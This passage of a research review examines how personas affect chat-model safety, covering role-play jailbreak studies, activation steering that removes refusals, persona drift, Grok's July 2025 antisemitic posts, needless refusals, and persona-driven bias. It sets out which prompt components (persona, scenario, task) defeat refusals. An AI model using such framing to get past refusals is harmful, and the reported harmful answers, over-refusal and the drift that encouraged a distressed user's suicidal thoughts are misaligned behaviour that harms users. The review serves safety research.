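Li and colleagues also tried adding five short exchanges in which the character talks about harmless topics, such as a daily routine. The average attack success rate fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma. It fell much less on the two Qwen models, from 25.2% to 22.5% on one and from 28.9% to 23.0% on the other.

Their explanation is that the examples prime the model for safety, because a conversation full of harmless answers reinforces its default behaviour. To test this, they gave Llama five neutral exchanges with no persona description. The attack success rate was 2.8%, compared with 3.3% without examples. This fits their explanation, but the drop is only half a percentage point, and the rate was already too low to fall much. The result is therefore weak evidence about why the rate fell by more than 11 points when the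 persona was present.

The control may also have been flawed. Li and colleagues ran it for all 25 profiles, replacing the content of each with the same kind of neutral exchange. The results should have been about equal, but the run labelled "careless" had a rate of 9.1% and the one labelled "conscientious and agreeable" had 0.6%. They suggest that even neutral examples carry signals about personality. Some trace of the personas may also have remained in the prompts.

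The character account offers another explanation. A list of adjectives doesn't specify whether a careless person is careless about deadlines or about other people's lives, and five ordinary exchanges make the first reading more likely. Both explanations could be right, but neither accounts for why the examples had so little effect on Qwen. At least for Llama and Gemma, tests that use only a list of bad traits may overstate the risk from a character whose conversation so far has been ordinary.

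### Personas that make a model refuse more

A persona can also strengthen refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six open models. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and the other four had a general attitude, such as a safety monitor and a highly compliant assistant. With the longest version of the safety monitor prompt, Qwen2.5-7B refused 70.9% of the jailbreak attempts in the JailbreakBench test set, up from 53.2%.

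The test used only 79 prompts, so the rise is from 42 refusals to 56. The lower figure also matches the model's score with an empty system prompt. With its default helpful-assistant prompt, the model refused 55.7% of prompts, so the gain over normal use is about 15 points instead of 18.

Some of the gain comes from the prompt's explicit instruction to keep firm boundaries against harmful content. Villain prompts that tell the model to ignore rules have the same problem in reverse. The shortest version of the safety monitor prompt mostly avoids this problem because it only tells the model that it is a safety monitor. It raised refusals by 8.9 points, about half as much as the longer prompt. The label alone appears to have an effect, but the evidence is limited because the increase amounts to only seven prompts out of 79.

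Results varied on other models. In a comparison that used an expert persona matched to each task, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals rose from 66.5% to 79.0% on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and from 19.0% to 29.1% on JailbreakBench. Mistral-7B refused 68.4% of the JailbreakBench prompts with or without the persona. Two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived a model's earlier training. That seems reasonable, but the near-zero rates may partly reflect how the experiment counted refusals. Li and colleagues found that a larger model of the same kind gave mostly safe answers.

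The average refusal rate over all twelve personas may be more informative about ordinary use. On HarmBench it was 62.3% for Qwen, against 62.0% with the default prompt, and 68.8% for Llama, against 66.5%. Most of the twelve are competent professionals, and giving a model such a role barely changed how often it refused. Role-playing alone therefore does not seem to weaken refusals. This fits poorly with a simple version of the competing objectives account, in which any added role competes with safety, though a job title may demand too little of the model to test that account properly.

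The expert personas reduced factual accuracy. Hu and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Qwen's score fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert prompts and to 66.3% with the longest. In one example from a separate test, Mistral correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, then got it wrong when told that it was a mathematician. Longer descriptions tended to increase refusals more but also reduce accuracy more. The researchers suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts.

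Llama's score fell far more, from 68.4% to 46.3%. In social sciences it scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A lack of knowledge alone would not normally produce a score below chance. The prompt may have disrupted how the model chose between the letters A to D, in which case the drop in score overstates how much knowledge became unavailable.

Hu and colleagues then designed a method called PRISM to keep the benefits of persona prompts without the losses. The model writes questions suited to each persona and answers them with and without the persona prompt. It then compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. A LoRA adapter learns to produce the winning answers without the persona prompt, and a small classifier decides for each new question whether to switch the adapter on. On Qwen, PRISM raised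 average refusals across three safety tests from 60.3% to 63.7% and left the MMLU score unchanged. Prompting with the matching expert persona raised refusals to 67.3% but lowered the MMLU score to 69.0%. On Llama, PRISM didn't change refusals.

None of these safety tests includes harmless requests, so the safety monitor may also have increased over-refusal.

### The effect fades in long conversations

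*Persona Non Grata* and the PRISM experiments test personas mainly on isolated requests, but people may talk to a character for hours. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and members of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families. They played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*.

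To avoid the expense of running a separate long conversation for every test question, the experimenters generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points and added the test question at each point. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip. The safety questions came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, so the study could also measure over-refusal.

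At the start, models with a persona answered more of the harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more of the harmless ones. The persona therefore made the models worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just more permissive. Some needless refusals seem to come from the character's temperament. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini as the teenager Juno MacGuff objected that she was nobody's personal assistant. Without a persona, Gemini said that Minnie lives in a fictional world and named Mickey's Toontown.

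As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests and came to resemble the versions without a persona. When asked how to hurt someone as badly as possible, Gemma-3-27B playing Lestat offered suggestions at first but refused outright after 102 rounds. The personas' personality scores also moved toward those of the model without a persona, and phrases typical of the default assistant, such as references to being an AI, became more common. By the end, an automated search found about 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from those of the model without one.

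The character account predicts the observed return of refusals as the character fades. The competing objectives account predicts it too, because the persona instruction makes up a shrinking share of a growing prompt and may lose influence. The experiment with harmless examples suggests a third explanation. Five harmless exchanges were enough to cut harmful answers sharply on Llama and Gemma, and a hundred rounds of interview questions and travel plans supply a hundred. The recovery may therefore depend partly on the conversation's topic, and it might not appear in a long conversation that drifted toward violence.

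Over-refusal, or needless refusal, rose during the interviews but not during the task conversations, even though the characters faded faster in the task conversations. If the models were simply returning to their defaults, over-refusal should have fallen in both. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that larger models kept their characters better and differed less from the same models without a persona, though some differences remained. A judge model scored the refusals, counting only explicit ones.

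The practical risk may therefore be greatest in the first few exchanges, since conversations of 100 rounds are rare. The ones in this study were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

### Grok in July 2025

A public failure in July 2025 involved instructions about attitude rather than a named character. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR reported on 9 July that xAI had recently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction after the posts appeared.

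xAI apologised on 12 July in a statement on X. It blamed an update to code that supplied instructions to the chatbot and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. The update had been active for 16 hours. According to the statement, it brought back old instructions to be blunt without fear of giving offence, to reflect the tone of the post being answered and to reply like a human. xAI said these lines had led Grok to favour engaging replies over its own values, and to echo extremist posts when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

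This explanation, which comes from the company responsible, is essentially the competing objectives account. The character account could also explain the same events, because the instruction to match other people's tone let users partly determine which character Grok played. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through experiments, but its statement gave no results. Outsiders could not rerun the system as it was during those 16 hours, so they could not check xAI's claim that the model itself played no part. It is also unclear how much the instruction reported by NPR contributed, since xAI blamed different lines.

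## Does a model in role still recognise a harmful request?

A model in role mostly still recognises a harmful request, as far as anyone can tell from its activations. When role-play leads a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse, its activations still distinguish the request from a harmless one while it reads, but much of that difference has gone by the time the answer begins. The main evidence comes from *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, which compared activations for harmful and harmless requests in four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B). Other researchers have induced personas by steering, and their results are striking but harder to apply to ordinary role-play.

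### Following matched requests through a role

The experimenters took 920 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions into four role-play prompts, which cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence colonel, a historical security analyst or a red-team operator (someone who simulates attacks to test defences). Each prompt placed the request inside a scenario and followed it with a task, rules and output instructions. With these prompts, average refusal rates fell from 41–99%, depending on the model and test set, to about 10% or less.

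At each layer, the experimenters averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. They measured this contrast in two places. One was the request itself, and the other was the handful of tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the model reads just before it writes. Let r be the contrast without role-play and d the contrast with it. The projection score measures how much of r remains in d:

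score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as usual along its usual direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. Suppose r is (5,0) in both places. If d is (4,1) at the request, the score there is (4 × 5 + 1 × 0) / 25 = 0.8. If d is (0.5,1) where the answer begins, the score is 2.5 / 25 = 0.1. The contrast there has a length of about 1.1 instead of 5 and points in a different direction.

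Both changes occurred in the real models. In Llama's last layers, the AdvBench contrast kept 99% of its normal length at the request but only 29% at the start of the answer, where its direction also changed more. The table gives the range of AdvBench scores for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers only requests that the model refused without role-play.

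| | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play reversed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The score at the request was about the same whether or not the model refused, so a loss of recognition there doesn't explain the lost refusals. At the start of the answer, the score was two to three times as high when the model still refused as when it didn't. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Qwen3 never refused these AdvBench requests in role, so its scores can't be compared between refused and unrefused requests, but its scores of 0.76 and 0.07 resemble those in the first row.

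Some comparisons are based on very few refusals. With the threat analyst prompt, for example, Llama still refused only 4 of 457 requests. The gap between the two groups persisted when the experimenters kept only prompts with at least 20 remaining refusals, so the small number of refusals probably doesn't explain it.

Having Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much. In role, it gave harmful answers to 91.6% of the AdvBench requests with reasoning on, compared with 97.4% with it off.

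### How far the contrast measures recognition

Part of the result follows from the models processing text from left to right. A task description placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request, only those at later positions, including where the answer begins. The persona and much of the scenario come before the request, so they could have weakened the contrast at the request, but apparently did so only slightly.

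A contrast between a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests is also a modest form of recognition, because the two versions differ in wording and any model that processes the words will represent them differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined which information refusal depends on. Its main test swapped parts of an open model's (OLMo-3's) internal representation of morality between matched requests. Swapping larger parts changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single "harm" direction could produce. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation.

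Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction cut refusals from 25% of requests to none, but lowered its score on moral judgements only from 0.75 to 0.73. A model can therefore judge an act to be wrong and still help with it. This causal test covered only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and Llama's refusals seemed to depend on broader moral information. The projection score cannot show whether a model in role keeps a narrow signal of harm, a fuller understanding of why the request is wrong, or both.

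The contrast is a difference between two averages, so the score where the answer begins could also be low because the role made the harmless requests look more harmful. This is plausible because, in later tests with the scenario and task text in place, a judge model found harmful content in 32% to 43% of the models' answers to harmless requests. A prompt that asks for an attacker's tactics seems to draw out some harmful content whatever the request.

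For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests also came with the system message "You are a helpful assistant", and the role-play prompts did not. The fall in refusals and the change in scores therefore combine the effects of adding a role and removing that message. This confound matters particularly for the character account, because the missing message names the Assistant character.

Gemma's format has no place for a system message, so the lack of one in the role-play prompts doesn't confound its comparison. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 52.7% to 4.2%, and its scores of 0.80 and 0.11 match the general pattern. The missing message also can't explain the gap between the two rows of the table, since every role-play prompt lacked it. But Gemma's results alone don't establish how much the missing message contributed in the other three models.

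### Restoring the refusal

To test whether the weak contrast causes the lost refusals, the experimenters added the missing part, r − d, to the activations where the answer begins and left the prompt unchanged. With the best settings, Llama refused every request in all four roles, and Gemma and Qwen2.5 did so in the military role. On Qwen3, the edit restored every refusal in the historical role but almost none in the military role. Removing the contrast from plain prompts stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

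These edits show that activations at this point can control refusal. The reported results make this control look more reliable than it is, because the experimenters used the same requests to build the edits, pick the best layers and strengths, and measure the results.

A second set of edits was tested more fairly, because the experimenters chose the settings on one set of requests and tested them on 258 others, although 230 of those had featured in earlier analyses. Each edit moved the activations toward their average without the scenario text. Harmful answers fell by 54.5 percentage points on Llama and 71.7 on Gemma, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 and 87.4 points. Both changes were smaller on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, where harmful answers fell by 36.5 and 13.2 points and refusals of harmless requests rose by 13.9 and 0.3. The experimenters did not measure over-refusal for the edits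 that restored every refusal, so how much those edits increase it is unknown.

In the military role, unedited Gemma gave useful, safe help with only 9% of the harmless requests, because most of its answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After one of the edits, it refused all the harmless requests, but the judge still rated 43% of its answers useful, because a refusal can include a helpful alternative. The edit made Gemma refuse almost everything and didn't restore its normal judgement.

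### Persona, scenario and task

The same study measured how much the persona contributed to the drop in refusals. The experimenters divided each role-play prompt into three parts (the persona, the scenario, and the task with its rules) and tested every combination. They kept the system message the same throughout, which removes the earlier confound. The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both test sets and all four roles.

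| Added to the request | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Task | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and task | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and task | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

With Qwen3 included, adding the persona to the scenario and task instructions raised harmful answers by only 12.4 points. In the three-model table, adding the persona last raised harmful answers by 14.4 points, while adding the scenario or the task last raised them by 29.3 and 29.7 points. The scenario and task instructions therefore each had about twice the effect of the persona in the full prompt.

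The persona had almost no effect alone, but it raised harmful answers by 31 points when only the scenario was present and by 25 when only the task was. The small increase when both were present may partly reflect how little refusal was left to remove. It is also the least certain of these figures. The judge model marked about 16% of the answers as uncertain, and if those labels and the ambiguous ones were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's effect could be negative. The effects of the scenario and the task would still be positive.

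This is good evidence for the competing objectives account. A job title alone had little effect, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of expert personas, while detailed instructions about what to produce had a large effect. The experiment is a weaker test of the character account, because all four personas are respectable professionals and none has a careless or malicious outlook that could have made a difference.

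One follow-up experiment bears on whether a model in role is only acting. In Llama, the scenario affected answers largely through three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56 points, while doing the same with random heads did not have that effect. The experimenters suspected that the three heads respond to the difference between carrying out a scenario and analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between prompts with those two instructions changed the answers, but so did swapping them between two wordings of the instruction to analyse, so the heads' function remains unclear.

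### Steering toward compliance

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward what they call a compliant persona by changing the models' activations instead of the prompt. They then tried to undo the effect. The table shows the results for Llama on 313 harmful requests. They steered at layer 20 of 32 in every row except the first.

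| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Steered | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Steered, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Steered, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Steered, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Steered, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

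Steering eliminated almost all refusals, but fewer than half of the answers were harmful. Zhong and Li call the remaining 56% degenerate and say they are typically incoherent or off topic. The label covers any answer that had no stock refusal phrase and that the judges didn't consider harmful, so it probably includes some refusals in unusual wording. Without steering, 26% of Qwen's answers fell into this category. Both steered models stayed coherent on 50 harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is, so the steering hadn't simply removed their ability to write coherent answers.

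The near-perfect restoration of refusals at layer 20 is weaker evidence than the result at layer 22. At layer 20, Zhong and Li add the persona direction and then immediately project it out, which largely undoes their own edit. By layer 22, two further layers have processed the added direction. Projecting it out there brought refusals back to 85.9% on Llama and raised them from 31.9% to 75.7% on Qwen, slightly above Qwen's unsteered 69.0%. Removing a random direction had no effect, so the recovery depends specifically on the persona direction.

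Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona stops the late layers from expressing it. Their design partly guarantees this result, because they added the persona at layer 20, where it could not affect anything the model had computed in earlier layers. Removing the direction at layer 18 did not restore refusals, but it could not have done so, because the steering came later. A persona prompt is present from the first layer and could act much earlier.

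Zhong and Li also tried adding the refusal direction back. Adding it at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised them to 65.5%. This seems to support the idea that refusal is blocked in later layers, but the failure at layer 14 is hard to interpret. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of the layer 14 answers as unsafe, yet a GPT-4o judge found almost no usable harmful information in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may fail in some separate way.

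It is also doubtful that Zhong and Li's direction represents a persona. They built it by contrasting instructions to answer every question in full with instructions to evade, withhold and refuse, so it is close to a direction for willingness to answer. Its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 on Llama (−1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 perpendicular), so it isn't simply the refusal direction reversed. Still, the finding that a model refuses less when pushed toward answering everything is weak evidence about the effects of playing a character. Zhong and Li also didn't test whether an equally strong push in a random direction would disrupt refusals.

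### When steering toward kindness removes refusals

Li and colleagues steered models along directions that do represent personality. Their most surprising result on Llama-3.1-8B came from a conscientious and agreeable persona. The model gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time when a prompt described this persona, and 81.8% of the time when steering produced it. The steered rate was the highest of all 24 personas, including the dark ones. Asked how to plagiarise without being caught, the prompted model refused, while the steered one called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and offered strategies.

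They attribute this partly to overlapping directions, since the direction for conscientiousness in Llama points slightly away from refusal. For each trait, the table lists this overlap and the attack success rates from steering toward the trait's high and low ends.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Steered high | Steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
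| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

For four of the five traits, the end that points away from refusal was the more dangerous one. The exception is extraversion, whose overlap with refusal is close to zero. This supports the explanation for single traits, but the explanation fits combinations of traits badly. For example, the "volatile aggressor" persona is careless, disagreeable and neurotic. On Llama, each of these traits points toward refusal, so the persona should have been among the safest, but its attack success rate was 70.8%.

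A simpler possibility is that strong steering damages Llama's refusals almost regardless of its direction. Of the 24 steered personas, 23 had attack success rates above 29%, compared with 3.3% for the neutral prompt. When Li and colleagues lowered the steering strength to a quarter, the average attack success rate fell below that of prompting, but the kind, conscientious persona remained more dangerous than the careless one. They also had a judge model rate how strongly each persona came through in everyday answers, and the standard strength matched prompting best. These checks make it unlikely that excessive strength alone explains the result, but the study still lacks a test with random directions.

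The reversal of safe and dangerous personas is also less general than this one case suggests. Across all 24 personas on Llama, danger rankings under prompting and under steering had a correlation of −0.37, which could be chance (p = 0.07). At a quarter of the steering strength, the correlation was −0.90, but this was based on only five personas.

The finding doesn't generalise well to other models either. On Gemma-3-27B, every steered persona had an attack success rate between 9.5% and 11.7%, about the same as the neutral prompt's 10.7%. On Qwen3.5-27B the range was 1.5% to 5.2%, and the kind, conscientious persona was the safest. Li and colleagues conclude that these models resist steering. But they checked only on Llama that their chosen strength produced the intended personality, so the other models' personalities may hardly have changed. On the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the kind, conscientious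 persona did raise the attack success rate, from 7.5% to 23.5%. The clearest replication was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where the rate rose from 6.3% to 51.2% at the standard strength, in a test on half of the subject areas.

The experiment shows that adding a good trait to the activations can remove refusals, but it does not settle whether the character account is wrong. On that account, a character's values determine whether the model refuses, so a kind and careful character should be safe however the model came to play it. Steering, however, does not reproduce the state that a persona prompt creates. On Llama, steering moved the activations three to five times as far as the prompts did, and their effects had little in common in the late layers. The direction for conscientiousness may also include an eagerness to complete tasks thoroughly, which would make harmful answers more thorough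 too.

### Personas for the user

A model may also represent what the user is like, and this can affect whether it refuses. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect on Llama 2 13B with 100 requests, most of them harmful, that a language model had reworded to look less suspicious. Llama answered 39% of them normally. When the researchers steered its representation of the user away from selfishness, it answered 52%. Steering directly against refusal raised the figure only to about 42%.

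Describing the user in words worked less well than steering the model directly. Most negative self-descriptions, such as selfish or power-seeking, made the model refuse more, but curiosity was the only good trait that made it refuse significantly less. The researchers speculate that the model discounts users' praise of themselves. The rise from 39% to 52% is 13 more answers out of 100 requests, and human raters agreed only moderately about which answers were harmful. The comparison with direct steering also depends on how well the researchers extracted each direction. Arditi and colleagues got far larger effects from a refusal direction on other models.

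Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the model describe its own activations in words, and found that some user personas led it to interpret a dangerous request more charitably. In that case the persona changes the model's recognition of harm. A request about poisons means something different from a toxicologist than from an angry spouse, and answering the toxicologist may be right. The projection scores in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* don't rule out such a reinterpretation, because the activations at a request interpreted more charitably could still differ from those at a harmless one.

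Ghandeharioun and colleagues also found that refusals form fairly late in the network. When they skipped the last layers and generated the first word of the answer from an earlier one, the model often began to answer requests it would otherwise have refused. Across all the layers they tried after layer 13, it answered 55% of these requests at least once. That figure is somewhat inflated because each request was tried at many layers, but it fits the finding that harmful content and refusal can coexist in the same model.

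User personas can also cause needless refusals. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), a separate study of factual questions, models responded that they did not know the answer in 868 cases where they had answered correctly without a persona. One model treated a retiree's question about Parkinson's disease as a request for medical advice and declined to answer.

### Distance from the Assistant

Steering toward single traits leaves out how far the current character is from the Assistant, which is the most important factor in the character account. Lu and colleagues built a measure of this distance for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five system prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

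That direction was almost the same in all three models. It ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, analysts and consultants, and the default Assistant was close to the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the models' fully played roles. A very similar direction exists in the base version of Gemma, so the model seems to have learned it mostly from pretraining text.

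Repeating the analysis with personality traits instead of roles put conscientious, methodical and calm at the Assistant's end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. This fits the strong effect of the careless persona prompt on Llama's refusals.

Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant end of the axis made them more likely to drop their identity as an AI and fully become a character, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Steering toward the Assistant end made persona-based jailbreaks less successful. Limiting how far activations can move along the axis, which Lu and colleagues call activation capping, also reduced harmful answers.

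A model can move away from the Assistant without being assigned a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. In their study, models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and other practical tasks, but tended to drift in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found instead that models playing fictional characters became more like the default model during long conversations. Those conversations consisted of interviews and everyday tasks, so the two results are compatible if the content of a conversation matters more than its length.

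Drift is probably the best evidence for the character account among these internal studies. No prompt told the model to play a role or follow special rules, so refusal had no explicit instruction to compete with. Sympathy with a distressed user could be a competing demand, which might plausibly explain the harmful reply, but it doesn't explain why the model's activations moved in the same direction as when it plays a ghost or a bard.

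Zhong and Li calculated the cosine between the refusal direction and their own version of the Assistant axis, and found −0.12 on Llama and −0.06 on Qwen. These values are compatible with the character account, although one might expect a clearly positive cosine if refusing were simply part of being the Assistant. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests while the model plays the Assistant throughout, so the subtraction cancels whatever the two conditions share, including the character. The two directions could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if the model refuses only when it is the Assistant.

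Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3's refusal direction with the closest equivalent in its base model and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155. By contrast, the model's representation of morality was essentially complete by the end of pretraining. Refusal therefore seems to be added in post-training, unlike the axis that separates the Assistant from other characters. It remains unclear whether refusal is specific to the Assistant or applies to every character the model plays.

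No study has yet combined the two methods to test this. One could run the matched requests through Li and colleagues' kind and careless persona prompts, which are about equally demanding, and compare the scores at the point where the answer begins. If the character account is right, the score should be lower with the careless persona. If the two personas gave equal scores and only longer, stricter instructions lowered them, the competing objectives account would be the better explanation.

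## Do personas spread misconceptions and unfair portrayals of people?

Personas can lead a chat model to state falsehoods and to treat groups of people unfairly, and refusal tests don't detect either problem. The evidence is strong for some personas and some models, but it mixes three behaviours. A model may play a character who is wrong, as when it speaks as Charles Darwin and denies that continents drift. It may assert a falsehood as its own answer, as when a friendly assistant confirms a user's medical myth. Or it may reason worse, as when it gets a chemistry question wrong because of its persona. It is often impossible to tell from the wrong answer alone which of these happened.

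### Toxic personas in early ChatGPT

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 90 personas, most of them historical figures, in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. They told the model to copy each persona's style and, in the main tests, to say something bad about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, races and professions. Perspective API, a scoring tool, rated the answers for toxicity (roughly, rudeness and disrespect) from 0 to 1. For each prompt, the researchers used the highest score among five answers.

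| Persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering a toxic request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The toxicity score for "a bad person" is nearly six times the score without a persona, but that prompt is more or less an instruction to be toxic. Toxicity is also a poor measure of unfair portrayal, since a rude remark about dentists scores high and a politely worded stereotype may score low. The comparison between targets is more informative. Some groups, including certain races, received about three times as much toxicity as others, whatever the persona. Because this difference appears across all the personas, it probably comes from the model, or possibly from the scoring tool, rather than from a character's opinions.

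### Identities that lowered accuracy

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) examined whether giving a model an identity changes how well it answers questions unrelated to that identity. They assigned GPT-3.5 each of 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a religious person", and tested it on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and programming. Each result is an average of nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the persona instruction.

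The disabled and religious personas scored on average more than 35% below a persona described only as "a human". This is a relative drop, so a model that normally answers 60% of questions correctly would fall to 39% or lower. The largest drop was 69%, for the religious persona on college chemistry. The "human" persona did no worse than the model without a persona, so a persona instruction alone did not lower the score.

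GPT-3.5 rejected the idea that disabled people are worse at mathematics when asked directly. But when it played a disabled person, it declined to solve a mathematics problem and gave the disability as the reason. Such abstentions made up 58% of this persona's errors. The rest were wrong answers that never mentioned disability, so users would find them harder to recognise as bias.

Safety training presumably covers questions much like a direct question about a group, and the fair answer is easy to recognise. A chemistry question put to a disabled persona doesn't mention fairness, but the model has to estimate what that person would say, and an association between disability and incapacity in its pretraining text can make it underestimate the person's ability. The stereotype then changes the answer without appearing as a claim that the model could reject. Instructing the model not to make stereotypical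 assumptions did little to help.

One of the three persona instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages this kind of guess. The wording can't explain the whole result, because under the same instructions the model did significantly better with an able-bodied persona than with the disabled one on 23 of the 24 question sets. But the wording does make the silent errors hard to classify, because an accuracy score can't show whether the model was acting out a person it took to be less able or the persona had disrupted its reasoning.

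Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo showed a significant drop for 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for the main version of GPT-3.5.

### Newer models

There is still a gap between models' statements about groups and their behaviour. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions that can't be answered from the text given, so the correct response is to say so, and a specific answer may reveal a stereotype. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 97% of the time when the questions named the groups, but 76% of the time when they only hinted at the groups through typical characteristics. Accuracy fell more for Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5-mini. These tests used no personas, but they support the explanation above because the models did worse when the questions didn't name a group.

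Reasoning before answering reduces measured implicit bias in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it cut an implicit bias score from 0.41 to 0.13 in GPT models and by a similar or larger amount in Claude models. Scores for Gemini and Llama models hardly changed.

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested whether a kinder personality makes a model fairer. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 personas high or low in one of six traits, including honesty and agreeableness, and asked questions of the same unanswerable kind. Their score combines how often a model errs with the share S of its errors that match a stereotype:

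bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2S − 1)

If a model errs on 80% of questions and 90% of its errors match the stereotype, its score is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.64, or 64 on the paper's scale from −100 to 100. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 for gender and race but 70 for physical appearance. The personas didn't lower such scores, and a low-honesty persona raised one for physical appearance to 100. Several of the published scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 questions per category, so small differences between personas mean little. When the models wrote freely, personas changed how positive the models sounded about all groups but had no consistent effect on the gaps between groups.

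Personas can reduce stereotyping if a model uses several at once. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B reason from more than one persona's point of view. This raised its accuracy on the unanswerable questions by about seven percentage points, perhaps because each persona's assumptions were easier to notice alongside the others'.

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated much of Deshpande and colleagues' design in Chinese. They collected over 1.4 million answers about 240 social groups from Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. Their most striking result was a more than 40-fold increase in toxicity when Ernie played "a dreadful person", even with a prompt to say something good about the group.

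That ratio is so large mainly because Ernie's normal toxicity is close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2 is a 40-fold increase, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which is about twice as large, is only a fivefold one. DeepSeek's toxicity rose more in absolute terms, by nearly 0.40 when it played ancient dictators, compared with about 0.22 for two of Ernie's persona categories. In Hunyuan, which refused far more requests, simple personas such as "a nasty person" added about 0.075.

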